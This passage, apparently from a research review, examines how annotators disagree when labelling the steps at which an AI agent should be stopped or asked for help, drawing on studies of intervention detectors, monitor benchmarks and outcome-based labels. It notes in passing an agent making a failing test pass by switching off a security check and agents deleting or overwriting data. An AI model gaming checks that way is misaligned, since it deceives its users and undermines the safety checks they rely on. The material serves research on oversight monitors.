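Guo and colleagues first trained models for all users together. The best, a fine-tuned Gemma 27B, had a step accuracy of 0.853, the same as never intervening, and an F1 of 0.302 on interventions. The test set had 251 steps and 37 interventions, so the published precision and recall imply that the model caught eight interventions, missed 29 and raised eight false alarms. Its accuracy was no better than never intervening because the false alarms offset the correct interventions.

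The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is the percentage-point gain in step accuracy from fine-tuning. Before training, Gemma flagged about 88% of all steps, so most of the gain came from flagging fewer of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and no fine-tuning, reached a slightly higher F1 of 0.318. It caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised 74 false alarms. Fine-tuned Gemma had the best timing score, 0.303, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without any training on the dataset.

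The team made the style-specific models by further training a smaller fine-tuned model, LLaVA 8B, on each group's runs. The hands-on and collaborative models had the best timing scores on their own groups, but the hands-on model did better than the takeover model on takeover users. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since the takeover runs contained only 11 interventions in 131 steps, compared with 37 in 296 for the hands-on group. They suggest that people who seldom intervene could use a model trained on people who intervene often.

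That may be sensible, but the comparison is fragile. If the takeover runs were split between training and testing like the rest of the data, only about two of the 11 interventions were in the test set. A borrowed model also carries over the habits of stricter users, which personal models are supposed to avoid.

The hands-off users got no model, but their runs don't show that they would never want an agent stopped. Their behaviour is a poor guide to their standards for situations they haven't faced. Someone who watched an agent look up baby names and mileages without objecting might still object to it deleting their email.

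Finally, Guo and colleagues put their models into a working browser agent called PlowPilot, which asked for help only when it predicted an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants back, and four came, joined by 12 people who had never used either system. The 16 participants' ratings on six questions about matters such as control, effort and speed were on average 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of the old agent.

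This is encouraging evidence that people like an agent that asks at selected moments, but weak evidence for personal models. Most of the people rating the new agent had never rated the old one, and participants weren't randomly assigned to agents. The four returning participants used the model for their own style, but the paper doesn't report which model the 12 newcomers used. No group tried PlowPilot with a general model, so the study can't separate the benefit of personalisation from that of asking less often.

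### New users and other people's runs

The main practical obstacle is the small amount of data per person. Annotators of the Gab posts supplied about 4,800 labels each, while users in CowCorpus saw an average of 137 agent steps each, which took them an hour or more. If a user stops the agent at 20 of 137 steps, the 95% confidence interval for their true stopping rate runs from about 9% to 21%. Even their overall strictness is therefore uncertain, and a useful model would need separate estimates for purchases, messages and deletions.

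A model of one user may also learn an absent-minded click as part of that user's standard, because there are no other votes to cancel it out. Asking the user about the same step on two occasions would help distinguish slips from the user's actual standard. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking annotators for this kind of consistency instead of removing those who disagree with others.

A new user has no labels. Demographic details worked poorly as a substitute in LeWiDi-2025's winning system, and Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender and education were not important predictors of disagreement. People's use of social media and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem were much better predictors. The equivalent for an agent would be to ask new users a few direct questions, such as how much the agent may spend without checking, or to give the detector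 a written user profile, as *SAFETY SENTRY* does. Partial pooling keeps the new user's model close to the average until the answers and the first interventions accumulate.

Another difficulty is that the labels come from recorded runs. A model of annotator C from Modgil's debugging study would predict what C thinks of a stranger's run, not what C would want from their own agent. People's judgments depend partly on the consequences they expect those judgments to have. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Similarly, an annotator who flags a step in a recorded run may well let it pass when stopping the agent would delay their own work.

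Models of annotators can still be useful for composing a jury, or as starting points for users who turn out to behave like one of the annotators. But they lack the moral authority of a user's own choice, because the argument for that authority depends on the user living with the result.

### Whose model governs

Modelling each annotator separately doesn't settle whose model should determine when the agent is stopped. Davani and colleagues take a majority vote over the models' outputs, which brings back the majority rule that perspectivists object to, only later in the process. Jury learning makes the choice visible but leaves it to the developer, who selects the jurors. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, argue that personalisation has the same limit, because it replaces the question of whose view should prevail with that of when it is appropriate to let each person's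 view prevail.

Whose standard an agent follows should depend largely on who bears the risk. When an agent shops for toothpaste, the brand and the number of interruptions are up to the user. If a user wants few questions and gets the wrong brand, the person affected is the one who chose the standard.

Other tasks expose people who had no part in that choice. One participant in CowCorpus, apparently testing the agent's limits, asked it to email someone to complain about their performance. An accurate model of this user would let the agent send the email, because the user asked for it, but the recipient might object. The same problem arises when an agent shares customer records or tidies a folder that colleagues also use. An employee's tolerance for risk also doesn't justify exposing the employer's data.

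An operator can respect users' preferences and still protect other people by requiring the same minimum set of stops for every user, covering steps that could harm others. Personal models can add stops but never remove these. A user can then choose to approve every purchase, but a user who never objects can't train the detector to let the agent send out a customer list.

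## The case for changing what annotators are asked

Majority labels, soft labels and annotator-specific models all start from the answers annotators gave. Some researchers think the problem is the question they were asked. "Should the agent be stopped here?" could mean "would you step in?", "does this break the operator's rules?" or "will the run fail if it continues?" Suppose an agent reruns a failing test for the third time. One annotator flags it because they find it irritating. Another doesn't because they know of no rule against it, and a third doesn't because they expect the agent to fix the problem. The vote is two to one against stopping, although each annotator may have correctly answered their own version of the question. Whichever method turns these votes into a training target, a developer can't learn from the result what the detector should do.

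Fleisig and colleagues list underspecified tasks among the reasons a single true label may not exist. They also cite a survey of paid online annotators in which over two-thirds thought knowing the purpose of a labelling task would help them.

### Imposing a policy or inviting a judgment

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset creators should choose between two kinds of instruction. Prescriptive instructions require annotators to apply one policy whether or not they agree with it, while descriptive instructions encourage them to use their own judgment.

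When annotators are told to apply a set policy, disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the dataset's creators should fix whichever it is. When annotators are asked for their own judgment, disagreement may be exactly what the researchers wanted to learn, although it can still come from carelessness. In that case, a low kappa is not a sign of bad data. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall between the two approaches, so they neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

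To show the difference, they had 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
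| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators in the last group agreed with each other no more than those in the first, and the posts they disagreed on didn't differ systematically between the two groups. People told to apply criteria but given only a short definition apparently fall back on their own views.

Modgil's annotators similarly had a rubric that left some questions open, such as how many repeats make a strategy a failing one. Their low agreement therefore can't show how well people would agree under detailed rules. Language models, at least, followed explicit rules almost perfectly in DelegationBench.

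What to ask annotators depends on what the detector is for. An operator that wants one standard for all its users needs annotators to apply a written policy, which those users can read and object to. A developer who wants to know what users prefer needs annotators to give their own judgments, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per item. An operator that combines a fixed minimum set of stops with personal preferences needs both kinds of label, collected separately.

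### Stricter rubrics

When agreement is low, researchers often tighten the rubric until it rises. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators coded chatbots' replies as "principled" or as "capitulation", and their agreement in a pilot fell below the team's threshold of 0.7. The team then required a verbatim quotation to support every "principled" code, made "capitulation" the default for ambiguous replies, and added a code for borderline cases. Kappa reached 0.74 on one chatbot's replies and 0.72 on another's.

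Part of that improvement probably came from the default, which settles unclear cases in advance and makes "principled" codes rarer by design. A rubric for stops could likewise set a default for unclear cases, either letting the agent continue or stopping it. Either default could raise agreement, but the resulting detectors would behave very differently.

A rubric can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how the designers of a scheme for classifying television violence focused on high agreement and achieved it, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, annotators would agree almost perfectly if a rubric told them to flag every command containing the word "delete", but the resulting detector would interrupt an agent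 clearing its own temporary files and miss one overwriting a customer database.

Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's intuition for concepts that are hard to define exactly, such as sexist language, and using precise rules for things anyone can observe. Judgments about agents involve both. Anyone can count how often a command has failed with the same error, but judging whether the agent is still pursuing what its user wanted takes intuition. A developer who tightens a rubric should therefore check it against something other than annotator agreement, such as the steps at which real users intervened.

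### Separate questions and graded answers

Modgil suggests predicting where to intervene separately from what kind of intervention to make. A developer can divide the question further. For the agent about to delete a folder of old invoices, annotators could say whether the user asked for the deletion (authorization), whether anyone could restore the files (reversibility), how much losing them would matter (severity) and whether this is the last chance to prevent the loss (timing). Annotators can largely answer the first two from the user's instruction and the system's settings. If they disagree about severity, the labels still record their agreement on the other questions. The operator can also change its policy later, for instance by allowing any deletion that goes to the trash, without paying for new labels.

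These distinctions affect what models do. When Pochampally made an action irreversible, the ten models in DelegationBench became 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to take it, although some of those scenarios also changed in other ways. What resolves a stop also depends on the reason for it. In a follow-up test where models used tools, answering "yes" to a question that asked only for permission led to the action in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%). When the question also asked for missing information, "yes" led to the action only 75% of the time.

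A graded scale can show whether two people see the same problem but have different thresholds for stopping the agent. Suppose A and B both rate a risky edit 2 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but A would stop the agent at 2 and B only at 3. They would disagree on a yes-or-no question about stopping even though they judge the edit equally severe. Each point on the scale needs a description, because otherwise one person's 2 may be another's 3. For example, 1 could mean a few wasted steps, 2 work the user must redo, 3 a loss that takes money or effort to reverse, and 4 a permanent loss.

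Separate answers still have to be combined, and the dress-code experiment mentioned earlier shows how this can go wrong. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, each banning three features. For every item, 20 people said which features were present without seeing the rule, and 20 others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. In all four settings, the answers about features implied more violations than the direct judgments. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 for meals and pets. Telling people about the setting, such as an office or school, didn't remove it.

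Classifiers trained on people's answers about features flagged more violations than people did when they judged violations directly. Accuracy fell by about as much as it does when 20% to 40% of the training labels are corrupted.

A detector built from answers about authorization and reversibility would probably also interrupt more often than people asked directly whether to stop the agent. Balagopalan and colleagues regard the direct judgment as correct because they want machines to reproduce human decisions about rules. The stricter labels might be better for an operator mainly worried about missed stops. Asking some of the annotators the direct question as well would at least show how large the gap is.

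When models do the labelling, even the format of the question matters. Pochampally gave each model the same 48 decisions in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 percentage points for the most consistent model and by more than 52 for the least consistent.

### A window of acceptable stops

A developer can keep near misses from counting as disagreement by asking annotators for the first step at which stopping the agent would be justified and the last step at which it would still work. Any stop within that range then counts as correct.

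Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, built a benchmark of 1,139 simulated runs around this idea. Each run has an earliest-signal turn, when the first warning appears, and a trigger turn, when continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the warning is a tag marking some files as critical assets, and the trigger is the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete them in bulk. A stop at turn $\hat{t}$ is well timed if

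$$t_{\text{signal}} \le \hat{t} < t_{\text{trigger}}.$$

GPT-4o labelled the turns and types of risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently labelled them again. Agreement between the two models had a kappa of 0.756. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 90.4% of the time, though checking a proposed window is easier than searching a run for one.

Sun and colleagues tested 16 models as monitors. The best, GPT-4o, stopped inside the window and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs. It stopped too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. Its score may have been helped by the fact that it wrote the original labels. On average, the 16 models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs.

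Some early stops were reactions to particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model QwQ-32B both originally stopped too early in more than 60% of runs. When the team replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, the stop moved from too early to inside the window in 10.1% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4% for QwQ-32B.

A developer could train on windows with a loss such as

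$$L = -\log \max_{t \in W} p_t \;-\! \sum_{t < t_{\text{signal}}} \log(1-p_t),$$

where $W$ is the set of steps in the window and $p_t$ is the detector's probability of a stop. The first term is small if the detector is confident at any one step in the window, and the second penalises early alarms. Training would also need runs without a hazard, because every run in PASTABench contains one.

The harder problem is that Sun and colleagues designed their runs so that a warning always comes before the harm. Real runs don't always follow that order. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. In each, they marked the decisive error (median about step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). So in many runs, it was already too late for a useful stop when the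 first sign of trouble appeared.

The team also showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the early part of 600 runs, half of them failures. Zhao and colleagues, the separate group that built the coding-agent detector described earlier, report that the model caught between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery.

The two annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed closely on the labels, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94. But both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain some of their agreement. The label "unrecoverable" also means only that the agent did not recover in that one recording.

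### Predicting failure and preventing it

Outcome labels go further and replace opinions about stopping with evidence of what a stop would achieve. Ideally, the label for step $t$ would depend on

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{stop at } t) - P(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{continue at } t),$$

and the detector would stop the agent when $\Delta_t$ is positive. A recording shows one outcome of one of these choices, so researchers have to approximate.

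The simplest approximation is to label every step by whether its run eventually failed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic this way on 7,636 steps. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. The team then used the critic to trigger interventions. Whenever the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and had it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

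On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, no version of this improved any of the three agents. At best, one agent's success rate stayed at 70.3%, another's fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, and the third's from 64% to about 38%.

The reason is that interruptions also break runs that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

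$$pr - (1-p)d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, $p$ was 89%, $r$ 12% and $d$ 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The critic helped there because the agent had few successes to lose.

The critic had learned to recognise runs that were going badly, but its labels contained no information about whether an interruption would help. On HotPotQA, interrupting one agent at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic and 53% for a rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5. All the harm there came from interruptions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded at once. Even a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that would otherwise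 fail would have added just 4 to 8 points.

These interventions were crude, and asking the user a well-chosen question might cause fewer runs to fail than a generic warning. But more detailed feedback had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the suspected problem, the success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for one agent and fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for another.

### Labels made with hindsight

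Zhao and colleagues' labels are closer to $\Delta_t$ because GPT-5.5 judged whether intervening would help the agent finish its task, and it could see the rest of the run when it did so. The team calls these labels hindsight-informed judgments because nobody reran the task with the intervention.

The detector, HiSentinel, has no access to later steps when it runs, so it was trained in two stages. First, a larger "teacher" model learned to predict the labels with access to the rest of the run. The small detector, given only the run so far and the proposed action, then learned from both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. It copied the teacher only on steps where the teacher was right and where access to later steps had made the teacher more confident in the right answer.

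HiSentinel intervened 242 times on the 50 software tasks. Using only information from before each intervention, Zhao and colleagues judged 109 beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The detector also raised the share of tasks solved by a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 60% to 66%. Unlike the critic in *The Intervention Paradox*, it gave specific advice and was trained on labels for whether intervening was useful. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their results don't establish which of these differences mattered.

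It is also unclear how much hindsight itself contributed. With a teacher that couldn't see what happened later, the agent completed 18 tasks instead of 22. But the number also fell from 22 to 18 when the team reused stored computations between steps to save time, a change that altered only 13 of 896 decisions in an audit. A difference of four tasks could therefore easily be noise.

Hindsight labels depend on facts the detector won't have. If a sensible edit fails because of a bug that nobody could have known about, the label may still be "intervene". If an agent runs an untested command on a live database and no harm results, the label may be "allow". Over many similar steps, good and bad luck average out, and the detector learns roughly how often such steps go wrong. With only a few examples, it learns to predict outcomes that were due to chance.

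In the human audit, reviewers checked the steps that GPT-5.5 had marked for intervention but didn't search the "allow" steps for dangers it had missed.

### Harm, missing alternatives and rare disasters

Both outcome-based studies measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they did so safely. An agent can make a failing test pass by switching off a security check. Under Vasudev and colleagues' method, a stop that prevented this would count as breaking a successful run.

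Cases in which a coding agent needs a person's permission or knowledge were also rare in ordinary logs. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in conversations where an agent had asked its user a question, but this approach leaves out cases where the agent never realised it should ask.

A developer can include harm in the outcome, but serious harm is rare. If it occurs in one run in 5,000, 10,000 recorded runs will contain about two examples, so labels for the most dangerous steps must still come largely from people's judgment or from simulated accidents.

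Simulation can also show what might have happened if the agent had been stopped or restricted. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) provides a template for restarting a recorded run at a chosen step, with the earlier messages and the state of the environment preserved, and trying an alternative there, such as requesting approval, narrowing the agent's permissions or blocking the agent's action. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, one rerun is weak evidence. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes nearly 400 runs of each branch, while about ten are enough if a stop raises success from 20% to 80%. Reruns are therefore more practical for decisive errors than for marginal ones. They also require an environment that the developer can copy, such as a simulated mailbox.

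Someone must still decide which outcomes are bad. A test suite can settle whether a bug is fixed, but annotators could easily disagree about whether an email complaining about a colleague's work did harm, just as they might about whether to stop the agent from sending it.

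## Whether disagreement is error, strictness or a different judgment

The four positions rest on different assumptions about why annotators disagree. Pooling votes into one label works best if most disagreement is error, whereas modelling individuals is worthwhile only if people differ in stable ways. A two-to-one vote on a single step could come from either error or a stable difference. Researchers need repeated answers from the same annotators, annotators' reasons, or patterns across many steps to tell them apart.

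### Five causes of disagreement

A simple model of the decision helps to separate the causes. Suppose an annotator believes that the agent will fix a problem unaided with probability $r$, that leaving it unfixed would cost $L$, and that interrupting the agent costs $c$. A stop is then worthwhile if

$$(1-r)L > c.$$

Say an agent is rerunning a failing test for the third time. Letting it continue will waste 20 minutes if it doesn't recover, and interrupting it takes 5. So an annotator should stop the agent if they think it has less than a 75% chance of recovering. One who puts the chance at 90% will let it continue, and one who puts it at 50% will stop it. They agree on these times but disagree about how likely the agent is to recover.

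Annotators differ in strictness when one requires a larger expected loss than another before interrupting, whatever the step. Someone who thinks an interruption wastes only one minute would stop this agent even at a 90% chance of recovery. Annotators differ in values when they weigh losses differently, for instance if one cares mostly about leaked personal data and another about wasted time. A slip is an answer the annotator would withdraw on a second look, such as one based on a misread command. If the instructions are unclear, annotators may be answering different questions.

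| Cause | What would remove the disagreement | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A second, careful look | One label pooled from several votes |
| Unclear instructions | A more exact question | Changing the question |
| Beliefs about the agent | Seeing what the agent did next | Outcome labels |
| Strictness | A common threshold | Soft labels, or one offset per annotator |
| Values | Only a change of mind | Annotator-specific models |

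Differences in strictness cause the least trouble. If annotators rank steps in the same order of seriousness and differ only in how serious a step must be before they vote to stop the agent, the share of stop votes rises with seriousness, so a soft label works as a rough severity score. The majority label is the judgment of the annotator with the middle threshold.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreements about chatbot safety into three similar groups. They recommend better training and quality control when annotators misunderstand the task, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when annotators hold different values. They add that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values. The same is true of stops, since defining "searching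 aimlessly" precisely requires deciding how much wasted effort a user should put up with.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty $\beta_j$, the annotator's general tendency $\rho_i$ (which includes strictness), and momentary noise $\sigma_{ijt}$. Only the noise changes when the same person labels the same item again. If annotators had no stable differences, they would disagree with each other about as often as with their own earlier answers, so any disagreement beyond that level comes from stable differences between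 them.

Researchers have run this test on other kinds of labels, with mixed results. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators rescored images after five months. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while scores from different annotators correlated at 0.673. So annotators differed from each other in stable ways, but much of the apparent disagreement came from individual annotators being inconsistent.

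In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity after correlations between annotators had been weak in the first round. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores. Fixed personal standards can't explain that. The annotators had probably come to understand the task more similarly, so unclear instructions may have caused much of the original disagreement.

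The closest equivalent for agents is in DelegationBench, where Pochampally included 16 scenarios that paraphrased others. Annotators gave a paraphrase the same response as the original in 40 of 48 comparisons (83.3%). Two different annotators chose the same response to a scenario only 66% of the time on average. Annotators' inconsistency with themselves could therefore account for about half of the disagreement between people (17 of 34 percentage points). This estimate is rough because there were so few comparisons (the 95% interval for self-agreement is about 70% to 91%) and because rewording a scenario can give annotators a good reason to change their answer.

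Annotators' confidence ratings are a poor substitute for having them judge the same scenarios again. One of Pochampally's annotators gave the top confidence rating to 155 of the 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.3 out of 5.

Self-consistency is also limited as evidence, because someone who misunderstands the task can misunderstand it the same way twice. Asking people the same question again separates noise from stable differences, but other tests are needed to find out whether a stable difference reflects a misunderstanding, strictness or a different judgment.

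### Judging one another's reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for errors by having annotators review reasons as well as labels. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

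The annotators approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it stood by their explanation, which was the case for 129 of the 878 distinct labels. Removing labels that the annotators who chose them no longer supported raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that the other annotators approved raised it to 0.69.

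The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because the filter removes labels that most colleagues reject. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of mistakes, although annotators saw their colleagues' explanations next to their own and may have been persuaded by them. Much of the variation also remained, as the average item had 1.76 distinct labels before the review and 1.50 after annotators had withdrawn some of their own.

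Leonardelli and colleagues explain that the LeWiDi-2025 competition used the first round of this dataset for its sentence-inference data. Systems therefore earned credit for predicting annotators' labels, even those the annotators later changed their minds about.

Colleagues' judgments of the reasons were a better guide to errors than the number of votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision. Ranking by the other annotators' approvals of the reasons scored 46.5%, compared with 40.8% for the number of the four annotators who had chosen each label, 32.5% for votes from 100 online annotators, and 14.7% for a random order. Checking reasons could also help with the security specialist whose lone flags the Dawid–Skene method treated as false alarms. If the specialist's reason is "this log contains a password",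 colleagues can check it and agree, even though none of them had noticed the password.

On agent runs, a colleague's reply to a reason could also separate the other causes. The colleague might answer "I missed that", "that isn't what we were asked", "the agent would have fixed it" or "true, but not serious enough". The last reply could reflect strictness or values. It would take several such replies to see whether the colleague sets a high bar for everything or only for some kinds of harm. But Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

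#### What a statistical split can show

Chew and colleagues used the second round of VariErr to estimate the sources of variation in the log-odds that one annotator (the judge) would approve an explanation written by another (the author). The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 for effects specific to an author-judge pair, and only 0.02 between authors.

Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual interpretations describe the data better than a single shared truth. Their results support a more modest reading. The largest component reflects differences in strictness, with some judges approving explanations more readily than others. Items mattered almost as much, and the estimate for judges rests on four people. The 16 author–judge pairs also include each annotator judging their own work, which could create a pair effect without any shared outlook. They caution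 that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, so a pair effect doesn't prove that several answers are valid.

The results also depend on what counts as an error. Items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30) when an error meant departing from the consensus label, but annotators varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05) when it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer. A developer therefore has to choose a definition of error before using such a model to decide whether there is a single truth.

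### Comparing the evidence annotators cite

If annotators disagree because one of them misread the material, they should point to different parts of it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The test used posts where all three annotators saw something harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or only offensive.

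For each pair of annotators, the team calculated the Jaccard similarity of their highlights, which is the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had a similarity above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average similarity was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

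Muhumuza and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that annotators saw the same evidence and drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The overlap does make widespread misreading less likely, but some is to be expected even from careless readers, because short posts have few words to choose from and almost anyone would highlight an obvious slur. An annotator who read the post properly and then clicked the wrong label would also highlight the right words. The overlap also doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because of strictness, values or a vague definition of hate speech. The team accepts that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

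This test should be more informative for agent runs than for posts, because agent runs are longer. Annotators could mark the lines of the log that worried them. If two annotators flagged neighbouring steps but cited the same failed command, they would have noticed the same problem and disagreed only about when to act. If one cited the failed command and the other cited an unrequested file deletion, counting neighbouring steps as agreement would hide the fact that they objected to different things.

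### Inferring an annotator's policy

Oesterling and colleagues try to infer each annotator's standards from the labels alone. They first use a language model to list concepts that might matter for safety, such as a mention of weapons, and record which are present in each conversation. They then fit a small model to each annotator's labels. In one version, this model is a set of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies and safe otherwise. Comparing two annotators' rules shows where their standards seem to differ.

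In one check, GPT-4o labeled data under two sets of instructions, one treating weapons as safe and the other treating drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. With five language models as annotators, the rule-based version correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels, depending on the annotator and dataset.

The team then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, but under some annotators' rules, conversations were unsafe because of what the user had written, which Oesterling and colleagues class as a misunderstanding of the task. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The team classes these as gaps in the policy.

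The rules don't supply those classifications. An annotator who objects when a chatbot changes the subject might be filling a gap in the instructions or have a considered view about how to answer a bigot. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show who disagrees on what, "but not why". The method is most useful for choosing which annotators to question and what to ask them.

It also needs a lot of labels. One of Modgil's annotators flagged six actions in one run, which gives a model almost nothing from which to learn a rule. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) had a similar problem with an annotator who gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The label patterns of annotators who labeled more items were a firmer basis for hypotheses about how they judged.

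A researcher can instead design the comparison in advance, as Pochampally did with the matched pairs on scope. A missing request changed some annotators' votes far more than others', but the pairs don't show whether the annotators differed in their values or in how they read the instructions.

### How much unequal flag rates can explain

If two annotators differ only in strictness, meaning they rank steps in the same order but use different thresholds, the stricter one flags every step the other flags, and some more. Anyone can check for this pattern without collecting more data.

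Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of steps that A and B flag. Write $a$ for the share that only A flags and $b$ for the share that only B flags. Steps that both flag count equally towards $p_A$ and $p_B$, so $p_A - p_B = a - b$. The total share on which they differ is $a + b$, which equals the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus twice the smaller of the two:

$$P(\text{differ}) = |p_A - p_B| + 2\min(a, b).$$

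The first term is the minimum disagreement between two annotators who flag different numbers of steps. If one flags 8 steps and the other flags 15, they must differ on at least 7, however similar their judgment. The second term is zero when one annotator's flagged steps include all of the other's, so a difference in strictness alone can't make it positive.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) applies this identity to 880 automated raters, made by combining 11 language models with different prompts and scoring rules. Among the raters that ranked patients reasonably well, two picked at random disagreed about 40% of participants when deciding whom to flag. The difference in how often the two raters flagged participants made 38 of those 40 percentage points unavoidable, so nearly everyone flagged by the rater with the shorter list was also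 flagged by the other.

The same calculation gives a very different result for people judging agents. The figures below come from the flag counts and agreement rates that Modgil and Pochampally published.

| Pair | Items on which they differ | Forced by unequal rates | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modgil, A and B | 8 of 56 | 2 | 6 |
| Modgil, A and C | 17 of 56 | 7 | 10 |
| Modgil, B and C | 21 of 56 | 9 | 12 |
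| Pochampally, A and B | 34 of 156 | 12 | 22 |
| Pochampally, A and C | 31 of 156 | 3 | 28 |
| Pochampally, B and C | 41 of 156 | 15 | 26 |

Because annotators flag at different rates, 18 of the 46 differences in Modgil's run and 30 of the 106 in DelegationBench are unavoidable. Strictness alone can't explain the rest. The clearest case is Modgil's B and C. If B were only more lenient than C, all six of B's flags would be among C's 15, but none is. A model that gives each annotator only an offset for strictness would miss most of this disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly finds that differences in text labels may depend more on how individuals react to particular items than on annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

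#### Why the remainder doesn't identify the cause

A few slips on top of different thresholds could produce the same remainder. In Modgil's run, changing eight of the 168 answers would make the three lists perfectly nested. C would need three more flags, A two fewer and B three fewer. That is about 5% of the answers, the same rate as in the blind study by Zavattari and colleagues, where three mistyped answers were confirmed in 60 episodes and there may have been others. Eight is the minimum, so the true number of slips would probably have to be higher, but the possibility is realistic.

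Timing can also create a remainder. If B flags the start of a problem and C flags the next action, the identity counts two differences in opposite directions, even though B and C noticed the same problem.

Other features of the run suggest different judgments. A shared flags with C only early, at actions 0, 2 and 18, and with B only later, at actions 33, 42 and 44. C mostly asked the agent to clarify what it didn't understand, and B mostly asked it to reflect on its approach, so they may have been watching for different kinds of problems. But six shared flags would split this neatly by chance about one time in ten.

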